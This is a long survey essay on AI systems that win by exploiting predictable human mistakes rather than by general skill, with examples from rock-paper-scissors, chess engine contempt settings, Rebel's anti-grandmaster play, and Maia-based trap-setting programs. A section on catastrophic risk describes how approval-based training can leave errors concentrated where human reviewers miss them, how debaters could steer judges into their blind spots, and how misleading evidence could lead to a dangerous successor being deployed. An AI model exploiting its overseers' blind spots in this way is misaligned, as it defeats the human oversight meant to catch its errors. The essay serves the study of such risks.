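# AI Capabilities That Target Human Weaknesses Versus General Competence

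## Playing well and playing the opponent

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that competes with people, advises them or depends on their ratings can succeed in two ways. It can be good at the task, in which case it would do well against anyone. It can also exploit mistakes that people predictably make, an advantage it would lose against an opponent who did not make them. Most systems probably do some of both, and a winning record against people does not show how much each contributed. Evidence on when systems do each comes from chess programs, poker and Diplomacy agents, laboratory choice experiments, and language models that learn from human approval or try to persuade people.

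General competence here means ability that holds up against any opponent or evaluator, including one without human weaknesses. A human-targeted capability is an advantage that depends on errors people predictably make, and it shrinks or vanishes against opponents or evaluators that don't make them. A blind spot is a kind of error that people make often and predictably enough for another party to plan on. Game theory has older and more exact terms for much of this, and rock-paper-scissors is enough to introduce them.

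### Equilibrium, best response and exploitability

In rock–paper–scissors, a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is the other's loss. A player who picks rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent. This is an equilibrium strategy, which in a two-player zero-sum game means one that guarantees at least the value of the game whatever the opponent does. The value is the average result when both sides play perfectly, which here is zero. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* (Arai, Jacob and colleagues, 2025) describes equal random play as the only guaranteed way to avoid exploitation.

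Against an opponent who throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 per round. Rock breaks even and scissors loses 0.25. Always throwing paper is therefore the best response, meaning the strategy that scores highest against one particular way of playing. It gains 0.25 per round where the equilibrium player still averages exactly 0, but it is risky because an opponent who switches to scissors wins every round.

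Exploitability measures that risk as the amount a strategy loses, compared with an equilibrium strategy, to an opponent who knows it and plays the best response. Uniform play has an exploitability of 0, and always playing paper has the maximum, 1. The rock-lover's mild bias has an exploitability of only 0.25, so a player who always plays paper to punish it is four times as exploitable as the rock-lover.

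| Strategy | Average per round against the rock-lover | Average per round against always-scissors |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 0 | 0 |
| Always paper | +0.25 | −1 |
| Coin flip each round between the two | +0.125 | −0.5 |

In the coin-flip row, half the gain comes with half the risk. Richer games allow a better trade-off. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) used Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with a six-card deck of two jacks, two queens and two kings (*StratFormer*, 2026). Their method computes a strategy for an altered game in which the opponent follows a predicted pattern with probability *p* and otherwise plays freely. At *p* = 0 the result is equilibrium play, and at *p* = 1 it is a full best response to the prediction. Against one opponent who strayed from equilibrium at many points, *p* = 0.5 captured 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of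 its exploitability. A system can therefore target its opponent quite strongly and still lose little if it faces a different one. Heavy losses to a counter-strategy suggest targeting, but their absence does not rule it out.

In most games, an equilibrium strategy gains from an opponent's mistakes, unlike uniform play in rock-paper-scissors. *Student of Games* (2021) calls equilibrium play "perfect defence" and adds that it can win if the opponent errs. If rock-paper-scissors had a fourth throw that lost to the other three, a player choosing uniformly among the original three would win every round in which the opponent tried it, without knowing anything about the opponent. Beating people, even by a wide margin, is therefore not evidence of having targeted them.

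### One number for strength

Chess players and chess programmers usually measure strength by Elo rating, a single number for each player. The difference between two players' ratings predicts their score against each other. A player rated A has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)) against a player rated B, with a draw counting as half a point. Equal ratings predict 50%, a 200-point lead about 76%, and a 400-point lead about 91%. After each game, both ratings move slightly towards values that would have predicted the result better.

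The Elo scale assumes that a single number describes a player's strength against everybody. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) gives rock-paper-scissors as a game where this assumption fails completely. If one player always throws rock, another always paper and a third always scissors, and each plays the others equally often, they end up with equal ratings. Those ratings predict an even match in every pairing, although the result is certain. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, proved that when players can't be consistently ranked by who is more likely to beat whom, their estimated ratings depend on who plays whom. For example, the paper player's rating would rise in a club full of rock players, even though that player still always throws paper.

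Elo also assumes that leads add up, so if A is rated 200 points above B, and B 200 points above C, A should beat C as often as a 400-point lead predicts. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) showed in *On the Limitations of Elo* that Elo fails even in some simple games where the ranking is clear. The rating of a program that has only played people may therefore include points it earned by targeting human weaknesses, and it would lose those points in a pool of machines.

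A highly rated player can still be easy to exploit. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) report in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that in 2022 the amateur Kellin Pelrine defeated KataGo, a Go program stronger than the one that beat the world champion Lee Sedol in 2016. An algorithm searching for weaknesses had found a simple strategy that consistently beats superhuman Go programs. Here a human targeted a machine's weakness, rather than the reverse, and the result is a reason to treat general competence as a matter of degree.

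### Learning without people and learning from them

How a system learned is some evidence of what it could be exploiting. In self-play, a system learns only from games against copies of itself, so it gets no practice at exploiting human blind spots that the copies do not share. If it then beats people, the natural explanation is skill.

A human model is a program trained on records of human behaviour to predict what people will do next. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) describes a common training method called behaviour cloning. A network assigns a probability to each possible action in a recorded situation, and training raises the probability of the action the person took. The records came from a version of the video game Overcooked in which two cooks share a kitchen, and there were only 28 to 31 recorded games for each new kitchen layout. Designers can use a human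 model as a training partner, as an opponent to plan against, or as a stand-in when testing on real people would cost too much.

Carroll and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, compared the two approaches in Overcooked, a cooperative game. Self-play agents did very well when paired with themselves. When paired with a human model, they did significantly worse than agents designed to play with that model. The pattern was similar but weaker with real people. The agents weren't exploiting anyone, but the result shows that self-play can miss something about people that agents can learn from records of human play.

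The weaker result with real people also hints at a problem with human models. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared games played by learned models with games played by people and found that the models did not cover the full range of human play. A system trained against a human model might therefore learn to exploit quirks of the model that no person shares, so beating the model is weaker evidence of a human-targeted capability than beating people.

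### Who the target is

Targeting can be more or less specific, and three levels are worth keeping apart.

Exploiting a weaker opponent doesn't require any knowledge of people. A player who expects the other side to make more mistakes can steer into long, complicated play and wait for those mistakes. This works on a weak computer program as well as on a weak human, so although it is a way of playing the opponent, it is not human-targeted in the sense defined above.

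A strategy aimed at people in general has to rely on some fact about people, such as their slight tendency to overplay rock in rock-paper-scissors. In *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) had 52 students play 300 rounds each against a program. On average, the students threw rock 106.6 times, paper 96.3 times and scissors 97.1 times. Always throwing paper against those totals would have produced about 9.5 more wins than losses per 300 rounds. But it would have stopped working fairly soon, since anyone can notice an opponent who only throws paper. *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors* suggests slightly overplaying paper for the same reason, but predicts that even this would work only briefly.

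Adapting to an individual player can work much better. Wang and colleagues' program combined several simple predictors. One tracked what the player tended to throw next given the last throw, another given the last two, and so on. In each round, the program followed whichever predictor had done best recently. It beat more than 95% of the students. In the detailed results for 11 of them, its lead after 300 rounds averaged about 36 wins, nearly four times the lead it could have gained from the general preference for rock. Different predictors worked best against different people.

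Arai and colleagues saw something similar in a larger group. Their 298 players finished an average of 15.4 net wins behind a program that learned from each side's last two moves. The players' habits almost disappeared when averaged across the group, with most response probabilities close to one third. Individual players used small sets of rules, such as repeating a throw after a win, and switched between them abruptly. They regained ground right after a switch because what the program had just learned about them was out of date. An advantage built on one person's habits is large, but it has to be kept up and does not carry over to the next person.

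### Targeting that nobody asked for

Designers may target human errors deliberately, as when they train a model of human behavior and then compute a strategy against it. That choice will be in the design documents. Targeting can also arise without anyone intending it, when training rewards whatever works on people and some of what works exploits a blind spot.

The main suspected cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that this kind of training makes outputs look correct to human judges, so the remaining errors are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Their argument does not require the model to be scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective), because selection for outputs that look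 correct is enough to produce this pattern.

The same training can make a model both more competent and harder to correct. Suppose, for example, that a model makes 100 mistakes. Reviewers catch 90% of the mistakes of one kind, of which there are 80, and 10% of the mistakes of another kind, of which there are 20. If training removes every mistake that reviewers catch, 8 of the first kind and 18 of the second remain. The model now makes about a quarter as many mistakes, but reviewers would catch only about 35% of them, down from 74%.

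### Why this bears on catastrophic risk

People oversee AI systems largely by judging what the systems produce. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement". Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, find such judgements at every stage of the training meant to make AI systems behave as people want. A system that is good at exploiting the errors people make is therefore good at getting past its own safeguards. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute describe a scenario in which AI systems take over more and more of the safety research, their work survives extensive human checking, and the developers deploy a dangerous successor because the evidence for its safety looked convincing.

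None of this requires a system that is better than people overall. The essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* makes a related point about a chess engine rated over 800 points above the human record. The engine wins even though it does not understand every position better than every human, and AI might likewise win a fight for control without dominating every field.

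Shi and colleagues offer more direct, though modest, evidence. On 3,957 safety-related questions, committees of three human raters and Anthropic's Sonnet model were similarly accurate, at 62.5% and 65.3% respectively. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, committees were right 36.7% of the time when unaided, but 20.6% of the time when raters first saw a short list of candidate answers from Sonnet. The comparison is observational, and the experiment did not involve training Sonnet to mislead anyone.

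The AI Security Institute post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* explains why being right about most things gives people little protection in debate, a proposed safety method. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides and humans settle the points that decide the argument. People may be wrong on only a small fraction of the questions they normally meet, but the trained debaters influence which questions reach them, and those could fall almost entirely inside that fraction.

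People disagree about how soon such abilities might matter. In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in a post reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* that he expected superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, thought that progress would probably be slow and that defences would improve alongside it. Both forecasts cover persuasion as a whole, including persuasion through good arguments, so neither shows how much would come from exploiting blind spots.

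Tests of general ability would probably miss the problem, though this is an inference from how such tests work, not an experimental result. A test that marks answers against a key involves no person who could be misled. In the example of the 100 mistakes, it would correctly show an improvement, from 100 mistakes to 26. To detect the fall in the share of mistakes that reviewers catch, testers would also have to give the answers to people and count the mistakes they let through.

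## Chess engine settings that assume a weaker opponent

A chess engine normally chooses its moves as if its opponent played as well as it does. Against a weak player, it may therefore accept a draw in a game it would have won by playing on. A setting called contempt makes the engine play as if its opponent were weaker. In its oldest form, contempt lowers the value the engine assigns to a draw.

Suppose an engine is choosing between two lines of play. Line A wins 30% of the time, draws 60% and loses 10%. Line B wins 45%, draws 25% and loses 30%. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5, A is worth 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.60 and B is worth 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.575, so the engine plays A. If a draw counts as only 0.4, A falls to 0.54 and B to 0.55, so the engine plays B. Its estimates of the two lines are the same in both cases, but the lower value for a draw makes it more willing to risk a loss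 to avoid one.

Older engines scored positions in hundredths of a pawn rather than as probabilities. A draw normally scored 0, and contempt changed that score. Mediocre Chess' *Contempt factor* gives the example of scoring a repeated position at −50, so that the engine avoids a draw by repetition unless it is more than half a pawn behind. Stockfish, now one of the strongest engines, gained a similar setting in 2012. Costalba (2012), in *Add experimental contempt factor*, called it "very crude and very basic", since it changed only the score of draws by repetition or under the fifty-move rule.

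The right draw score depends on who is playing. Against a much lower-rated opponent, a draw is a disappointing result. In *The importance of contempt*, Don described watching the engine Komodo nearly accept a draw with a much weaker program at a tournament in Leiden because its draw score was fixed at zero. In *dynamic draw scores (dynamic contempt)*, Crafty's programmer Robert Hyatt, posting as bob, discussed calculating the draw score from the difference between the two players' ratings. The setting can also make an engine seek a draw. Brunjes wrote in *Rebel Century review* that users of the commercial program Rebel could make it give up as much as a pawn and a half to reach one, which he thought sensible only against a grandmaster or when a draw would win the tournament.

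### What contempt costs against an equal

If the engine's estimates are right and the opponent is equally strong, choosing B over A loses 0.025 points per game on average, or 2.5 points over a hundred such games. Contempt doesn't change the choice when the same line is better at either draw value, so the total loss depends on how often contempt changes the move and how much worse the new move is.

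A poster in *Contempt and the ELO model* noted that contempt should improve an engine's results against weaker engines and worsen them against stronger ones, and that the standard Elo model cannot represent this because it gives each engine a single number.

Programmers disagreed about how much this matters. Don expected the effects to roughly cancel if each engine used a contempt value suited to its opponent. BubbaTough replied that this would be true only if contempt changed nothing but the draw score. In *The Price of Contempt and Armageddon*, Rosenthal reported in 2019 that the engine Winter had become weaker after gaining a contempt setting, even with contempt at zero, but expected to be able to fix this.

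### Anti-grandmaster play

An engine can change the value it assigns to a draw without predicting what kind of mistake the opponent will make. Some commercial programs of the 1990s went further and steered toward positions that people in particular handle badly.

The best documented example is Rebel, by the Dutch programmer Ed Schröder, which played eight games in July 1998 against Viswanathan Anand, then ranked second in the world. *Anand vs Rebel* (Schröder, 1998), written that March, describes experiments with an "anti-Anand style" of open positions, aggressive play and occasional odd pawn moves, which would create positions "unusual for the human brain". In an open position, few pawns block the pieces, so games are often decided by short, exact sequences of captures and threats. In a closed position, the pawns lock against each other and long-term plans matter more. Computers of the time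 were much better at open positions than closed ones.

Rebel (1998) described the finished feature, "anti grandmaster play", as steering towards positions where the program was usually accurate and away from those where it was not. The feature was also meant to make the program play differently from Rebel 9, which Anand could study because it was on sale. In *REBEL Not To Play Other Computers*, an interview after the match, Aaron asked Schröder to define the style. Schröder mostly talked about the initiative, the ability to make threats that the other side has to answer. He said that grandmasters had always taken it from Rebel in earlier games, and that the new version would sometimes reject the move the normal program preferred and play one that kept the initiative and confused the grandmaster.

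Rebel won 5–3. The Rebel 10 manual says its makers believed the score would have been lower without the setting, but they played no comparison match with it off. Half the games were blitz, a very fast form of chess that suits computers, and eight games are far too few to distinguish a modest improvement from luck. Schröder's estimate that the new style might add fifty or even a hundred Elo points against people was a guess.

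Rebel had also done well against people before the setting existed. At the Aegon tournaments, where people played against computers, it scored 25 points from 36 games between 1991 and 1997, the best percentage of the twelve main programs. Its rival Fritz scored 20½ from 36. Schröder told Aaron that the two programs were equal when they played each other, and attributed Rebel's better record against people to its more positional style. A gap of 4½ points over 36 games each could easily be chance, so these results are only weak evidence that engines equally strong against machines can differ in strength against humans.

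Rebel's makers tested the anti-grandmaster version against other programs. They would have accepted a drop of up to 5% in its score, but over hundreds of games it scored better than the normal version. If that result was sound, the setting was at least partly a general improvement, and its name was misleading. Later evidence suggests that the setting did not make the program stronger in general. The manual said that any change from the program's default settings would weaken it, and Rebel's *Chess in 2010* lists the program with anti-grandmaster play switched off in an engine competition where entrants used their default or strongest settings.

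The version in that competition, Rebel 10.0c, also shows that tuning can favour machine opponents. Schröder had removed some of the program's chess knowledge, which made it 30% faster, and used the extra speed to search for tactics. Schröder said this made it better against computers but worse at positional play, and that programs developed this way risked becoming weaker against people. In response, the company divided the work so that Schröder would concentrate on human-like positional play while Christophe Théron developed a separate program, Chess Tiger, to beat other computers.

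Other engines also had anti-human features. In the forum thread *Anti-Human feature*, the programmer lucasart suggested combining contempt with penalties for exchanging pieces and for "pawn rams", where two opposing pawns block each other, to stop cautious human players from building a wall of pawns across the board and waiting for a draw. Lucasart accepted that an engine with these rules would lose Elo in rating lists based on games between engines. Lyudmil Tsvetkov objected that a knowledgeable person would learn to exploit the engine's inferior moves, and that the rules wouldn't work against attacking players such as former world champion Mikhail Tal. Neither side offered test results.

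Crafty had a separate library of opening moves for games against computers. According to its version history, which Corbit (2000) reproduced in *What has happened with Crafty?*, this library should leave out unsound lines that are "fine against humans". Crafty's evaluation also penalised blocked positions. When Serrano, in *Draw detection code for closed positions in Crafty 20.0*, proposed a way to recognise them with less computation, Hyatt replied that Crafty seldom reached such positions anyway, while the detection code slowed it down in every game.

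Hyatt also found a human weakness unrelated to the position on the board. In *Programs designed for especially good results against humans*, JensBNielsen asked whether anyone had written a program that unsettled people by replying instantly. Hyatt had done something similar in blitz games with Cray Blitz, an earlier program. Grandmasters tended to speed up to match it and made more tactical errors, even when they had plenty of time left.

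### Leela's win, draw and loss probabilities

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source neural-network engine, introduced a more systematic form of contempt in 2023. One part of its network, the policy, proposes moves to examine. Another estimates the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. These probabilities give more information than a single score, since a position can be equal because nobody can make progress or because either side might win. Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) describes a long game that the network rated a dead draw from early on.

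The new setting first converts the win probability W and the loss probability L into an average advantage, μ, and a spread, s. One can picture the possible outcomes of the game as a bell-shaped curve centred on μ, with s as its width. Outcomes above +1 are wins, those below −1 are losses, and everything between is a draw:

W = 1 / (1 + e^((1 − μ)/s))

L = 1 / (1 + e^((1 + μ)/s))

Solving these for the spread gives

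s = 2 / [ln(1/W − 1) + ln(1/L − 1)]

and the average advantage is

μ = (s/2) × [ln(1/L − 1) − ln(1/W − 1)]

When μ is 1, the win probability is exactly 50%. This matches the scale in Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation*, where a score of +1.00 means White has a 50% chance of winning.

Ajedrecista's *WDL contempt of Lc0 is inversely proportional to (drawelo)^2* gives the contempt value of a position as s². ChessEngineLab's *Evaluating Sharpness using LC0's WDL* uses the same quantity to measure how easily either side could go wrong. Stockfish scored two positions at about half a pawn in Black's favour, but their s² values were 1.8 and 0.14. In the first, White was down a piece and three pawns, but Black was struggling to bring pieces into play.

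Leela then adjusts both numbers using an assumed rating and a rating gap, which the user supplies. A lower assumed rating means less accurate players and fewer draws, so Leela widens the spread. The rating gap moves the average advantage towards the stronger side, especially in sharp positions. Leela converts the adjusted numbers back into probabilities, which its search uses to compare moves.

The two lines from the start of the section show how this can change a decision. The table raises μ by 0.2 × s², an amount chosen for illustration, and keeps the spread the same.

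| | Line A | Line B |
|---|---|---|
| Average advantage μ | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Spread s | 0.66 | 1.91 |
| Expected score before | 0.60 | 0.575 |
| Expected score after | 0.62 | 0.66 |

Line B now scores higher than line A, even though a draw still counts as half a point. The older method lowers the value of draws no matter who is playing, whereas this one estimates how much more often the stronger side would win.

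The developers also suggested settings for odds games, in which the stronger side starts without one or more pieces. For a game without a knight, they recommended an assumed rating of 2700 and a contempt of 250. An engine that assumes its opponent will make errors can look for complications, whereas one that assumes perfect replies has little basis for choosing between losing positions. Leela played reasonably when missing both a rook and a knight, but poorly when missing a bishop.

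Contempt is also limited because it doesn't change the policy, which still proposes the moves it would against an equal. The search needs time to find moves that score better under the adjusted probabilities, so the developers advised letting it examine at least 10,000 positions. They later built bots specifically for odds games and trained them against imitations of human players.

In *Getting Leela to analyse and play in the style you want!*, the English grandmaster Matthew Sadler (2024) used the setting to ask Leela for opening ideas for a 2700-rated player against a 2300-rated one in the Semi-Slav, a solid and well-studied defence. After a long search, Leela recommended advancing the g-pawn two squares on move five, where Black's knight could take it. Stockfish and Komodo, which were not using Leela's contempt, tried to steer the resulting positions back to equality. Sadler then played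 Black in three games against Leela and lost them all.

Sadler's losses are weak evidence that the setting works, since Leela would very probably have beaten him without it. The way Leela played is more informative. Sadler had never seen an engine play a dubious position like this, making quiet preparatory moves to maintain the tension instead of heading for safety. The assumed rating gap could also be too large. Leela's developers told Sadler that 400 points was near the limit, and when a reader lowered the assumed rating to 1800 or 2200, Leela started advancing its king up the board from move five.

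### Weak players or human players

Neither of Leela's two settings refers to people, so this kind of contempt exploits weaker opponents in general and is not a human-targeted capability. It assumes that weaker players make mistakes more often in sharp positions, but Sadler pointed out that this isn't always true, because it depends on the strengths of both players.

The rules about closed positions assume that people cope better than computers when the pawns are locked and worse when the position is full of tactics. But part of the benefit came from hiding the engine's own weakness, and a rival program with the same weakness would have had no reason to lock the pawns. Crafty's unsound openings and Cray Blitz's fast replies are clearer cases of targeting human weaknesses. Crafty's documentation recommended not playing those openings against computers, and programs do not tend to speed up when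 their opponents play fast.

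## Maia: chess networks that predict human mistakes

The anti-human settings of the 1990s relied on programmers' guesses about which positions people handle badly. Maia, a family of neural networks released in 2020, learned from millions of recorded games instead. It predicts the move a person of a given rating will play, even when that move is a mistake. Maia doesn't use its predictions to win, but another program can do so with a small change in how it compares moves.

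### How Maia learned to play like people

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, used the design of Leela Chess Zero but replaced its self-play games with human games from Lichess, a free online chess site. They trained the network to predict the move the person played. The nine Maia networks each cover a band of 100 rating points, from 1100 to 1900, and each learned from 12 million games between players in its band.

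Maia plays the move its network rates most likely, without looking ahead. Search is essential to Leela's strength, but adding a small search to Maia lowered its accuracy at predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points.

The test for each band used about 500,000 positions from games outside the training data. It left out each player's first five moves, since people often memorise openings, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left. Maia predicted up to 53% of the moves. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, put Leela at around 43% and Stockfish at around 38%, although the best versions of each engine in the original research reached 46% and 41%. No model could get close to 100%, because players with the same rating choose different moves, and even one person might choose differently on another day.

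Each Maia network was also most accurate for players near its own rating band, which wasn't true of the engines. Chess sites often make weak computer opponents by limiting how far Stockfish looks ahead. Every limited version that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested matched the moves of 1900-rated players better than those of 1100-rated players. A weakened engine can therefore lose as often as a weak person while making different mistakes.

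### How predictable human mistakes are

Maia Chess' *Introducing Maia* (2020), the developers' own account, reports that many of weak players' blunders were predictable, which they would not be if they were random. When a player made a terrible mistake, such as giving away the queen, Maia predicted that exact move about 25% of the time. A random guess would be right about 3% of the time, because a typical position offers about 30 moves.

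Some mistakes are also typical of particular skill levels. In one position, the networks for players rated 1100 to 1400 predicted a tempting pawn advance that lost most of White's advantage, while the networks for 1500 and above predicted the correct capture. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) compared Maia's moves with Leela's in positions where the two disagreed, and found most of the human biases it tested for in Maia's moves. One exception was people's reluctance to move pieces backwards, which did not appear in Maia's moves.

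McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a separate network to predict whether a player was about to blunder, but not which move the player would make. They counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. Half the test positions preceded a blunder, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The network was right 67.7% of the time from the board alone, and 71.7% when it also had information such as the players' ratings and remaining time.

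Another version predicted with 76.9% accuracy whether more than a tenth of players got a common position wrong. Almost all of the common positions came from early or late in games, because middlegame positions rarely repeat.

Blunders are much rarer in real games than in these tests. If one move in twenty were a blunder, and the network were right 71.7% of the time for blunders and sound moves alike, only about 12% of its warnings would be correct. The warnings would be unreliable, but an opponent could still use them to choose which positions to aim for, because a blunder would be more than twice as likely as usual in the positions it flagged.

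### Newer models of human play

Because the nine original networks were trained separately, they could predict that players would find the right move at one level, miss it at the next and find it again at the one after. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single network that takes both players' ratings into account. Its probability for the correct move rose steadily with rating in 27% of positions, compared with 1% for the original networks. The new network also gave higher probabilities to the moves people played, and the improvement was clearest for mistakes.

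Changing the opponent's rating altered up to 6% of Maia-2's predicted moves, while changing the player's own rating altered up to 22%.

In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a model called Allie to predict how people move, how long they think and when they resign. They tested several versions of Allie and the original Maia in 7,483 online games against 2,412 people. The best version of Allie differed from its opponents' level by an average of 49 Elo points, compared with 146 for Maia. Without search, Allie and Maia were both much too weak for expert opponents. The best version of Allie searches longer in positions where it expects a person to think longer.

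The newest Maia, Maia-3, came out in 2026. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, compared it with earlier models on the same 884,049 positions from blitz games:

| Model | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Original Maia, using the network nearest the player's rating | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

Maia-2 learned from slower games than these, which may partly explain its small lead over the original Maia. Monroe and colleagues also trained the same type of network on Leela's games against itself, and the new network made Leela more than 100 Elo points stronger. The same design can therefore learn to imitate people or to beat them, depending on what its training rewards.

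The very best players' moves are harder to predict because these players calculate more accurately than a network that doesn't search. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) takes the 16 moves that Maia-3 rates most likely, has Stockfish evaluate them, and uses another small network to adjust their probabilities. For blitz players rated above 3000, this raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1%. Only 105 people in the test data had ratings that high. At least 76% of the unfiltered data at that level came from chess programs or from accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules, so Carlson had to remove those games first. A similar method also worked in Go.

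Matilda contains a model of human play and a strong engine, Stockfish, which together are all a program needs to set traps for people. But Matilda is trained to predict the human move, so it uses Stockfish only to identify the mistakes a strong player would avoid.

### From predicting mistakes to playing for them

Maia imitates human errors but isn't designed to exploit them. In a position where most people would blunder, it usually blunders too. If its opponent blunders, it plays the move a person would play, which may not be the one that best exploits the mistake.

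Each Maia plays somewhat better than the people it learned from. Anderson and colleagues compare playing Maia 1100 to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. Maia's advantage over a single 1100-rated player therefore comes from making fewer mistakes of its own.

To exploit people's mistakes, a program has to change how it evaluates its moves. An engine normally judges a move by the result after the opponent's best reply, a method called minimax. With a human model, it can judge the move by its average result over all the replies the opponent might make, weighted by how likely each one is. If V(m, r) is the value of the position after move m and reply r, and P(r | m) is the predicted probability of that reply, then

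value against the best reply = the lowest V(m, r) over all replies r

average over predicted replies = the sum of P(r | m) × V(m, r) over all replies r

Suppose move X gains 5 if the opponent misses the right reply and 0 if they find it, while move Y always gains 1. Minimax assumes the opponent will find the right reply, so it chooses Y. If the opponent finds the right reply with probability p, X gains 5 × (1 − p) on average, which is more than 1 whenever p is below 80%.

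A riskier trap makes sense only against an opponent who is more likely to err. Move Z also gains 5 if the opponent misses the reply, but loses 3 if they find it. If they find it with probability p, Z gains 5 − 8p on average, so it beats Y only when p is below 50%.

| Chance that the opponent finds the reply | Move X | Move Y | Move Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.5 | 1 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |
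| 70% | 1.5 | 1 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 1 | −2.2 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | −3 |

To look further ahead, the program repeats the calculation, choosing the best move at its own turns and averaging over the predicted moves at its opponent's. This requires predicting how often people miss a reply, but not why. A wrong estimate can lead the program to choose the worse move. For example, if it estimates that the opponent will find the reply 70% of the time and the true figure is 90%, it will choose X and gain only half as much as it would have with Y.

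The probabilities therefore matter more here than how often the model's first guess is right. Figures from Tang and colleagues imply that Maia-2 typically assigned a probability of about 25% to the move a person played, compared with about 21% for the best original network.

Researchers had tried this kind of search long before Maia. In *Probabilistic Opponent-Model Search*, Donkers, Uiterwijk and van den Herik proposed a search that allows for uncertainty by considering several possible types of opponent. In *Probabilistic opponent model search in Bao*, Donkers, van den Herik and Uiterwijk (2004) tested it over 352,000 games of Bao, an East African board game. It sometimes beat minimax, even with imperfect information about the opponent. But Donkers concluded in a doctoral thesis that opponent-model search was "clearly less" widely applicable than people had expected.

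### Antimaia

Luke Salamone applied the idea to Maia with a program called Antimaia, which combines the Maia network for 1900-rated players with Stockfish's evaluations. For comparison, Salamone also ran Stockfish on its own. In both cases, Stockfish searched to depth 10, or roughly ten half-moves ahead. Each program played 200 games against Maia-1900, half of them with each colour, and won them all. Antimaia won much faster:

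| | Average length as White | Average length as Black |
|---|---|---|
| Antimaia | 37 half-moves | 43 half-moves |
| Stockfish at depth 10 | 70 half-moves | 67 half-moves |

In one game, Antimaia left a pawn as bait for two moves until Maia took it and lost its queen as a result. In another, Antimaia made a queen capture that Salamone calls objectively horrible, and won because Maia didn't respond correctly. An engine using minimax would reject a move like that as soon as its search found the right response.

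Stockfish had a perfect score, so Antimaia could not win more often. Its only measurable benefit was winning faster, which earns no extra points in chess. A better test would have used an opponent that Stockfish sometimes failed to beat.

Antimaia also had the unrealistic advantage of an exact copy of the network it was playing against, so its model of the opponent could not be wrong. Nobody has an exact copy of a person, and even Maia-3 mispredicts more than 40% of human moves. People can also become suspicious after falling into a trap, whereas Maia does not learn between games.

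All 400 games were between programs, and Maia-1900 played in every one, so some of the traps may have worked only because of that network's quirks. The results also don't show how much Antimaia's risky moves would hurt it against an opponent that answered them correctly.

### Changing the victim

In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) did change the opponent. They used a form of chess in which each team has a strong and a weak program, and a coin flip before every move decides which one plays. Both teams had Maia-1100 as the weak player. One team's strong player was Leela, and the other's was the expector, a program that uses models of the other players to choose the move with the highest average chance of winning over the next two half-moves.

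The expector's team scored 66.5%, even though the expector alone scored only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess. Its advantage came partly from leaving its own partner in positions that Maia could handle, and partly from setting traps for the opposing Maia. The expector's moves made the opposing Maia lose an extra 1.38 percentage points of winning probability on its next move, while Leela's moves did not have this effect.

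Hamade and colleagues then replaced the weak players with 23 networks that each imitated a particular person rated between 1400 and 1900. The expector still relied on the general Maia network closest to that person's rating. Its median score fell to 53.3%, but it did significantly better than Leela with 18 of the 23 networks. An approximate model of a person was therefore enough to give the expector an advantage, though a much smaller one.

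Programs designed around Maia-1100 did not always keep their advantage when Maia-1900 replaced it. Hamade and colleagues suggest that the stronger network avoided some of the traps, so the program had played a bad move and gained nothing from it. Programs designed around Maia-1900 kept their advantage with Maia-1100, perhaps because they took fewer risks.

In the clearest failure, programs trained with Maia-1100 lost when a version of Stockfish limited to the same strength replaced it, and programs trained with the weakened Stockfish lost when Maia-1100 replaced it. They had learned to deal with a particular way of playing badly rather than with weak play in general. But the replacement changed the strong program's partner as well as its opponent, so the losses could reflect worse teamwork as well as failed traps.

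A program can also set traps without being designed to. Another of the strong programs was Maia with search added, which looked for good moves using only Maia's predictions and evaluations. Its moves led the opposing Maia to make extra errors, though fewer than the expector's moves did. Allie's best version combines human predictions and search in a similar way, so some of its strength against people could come from traps. Its close match to their ratings doesn't rule this out.

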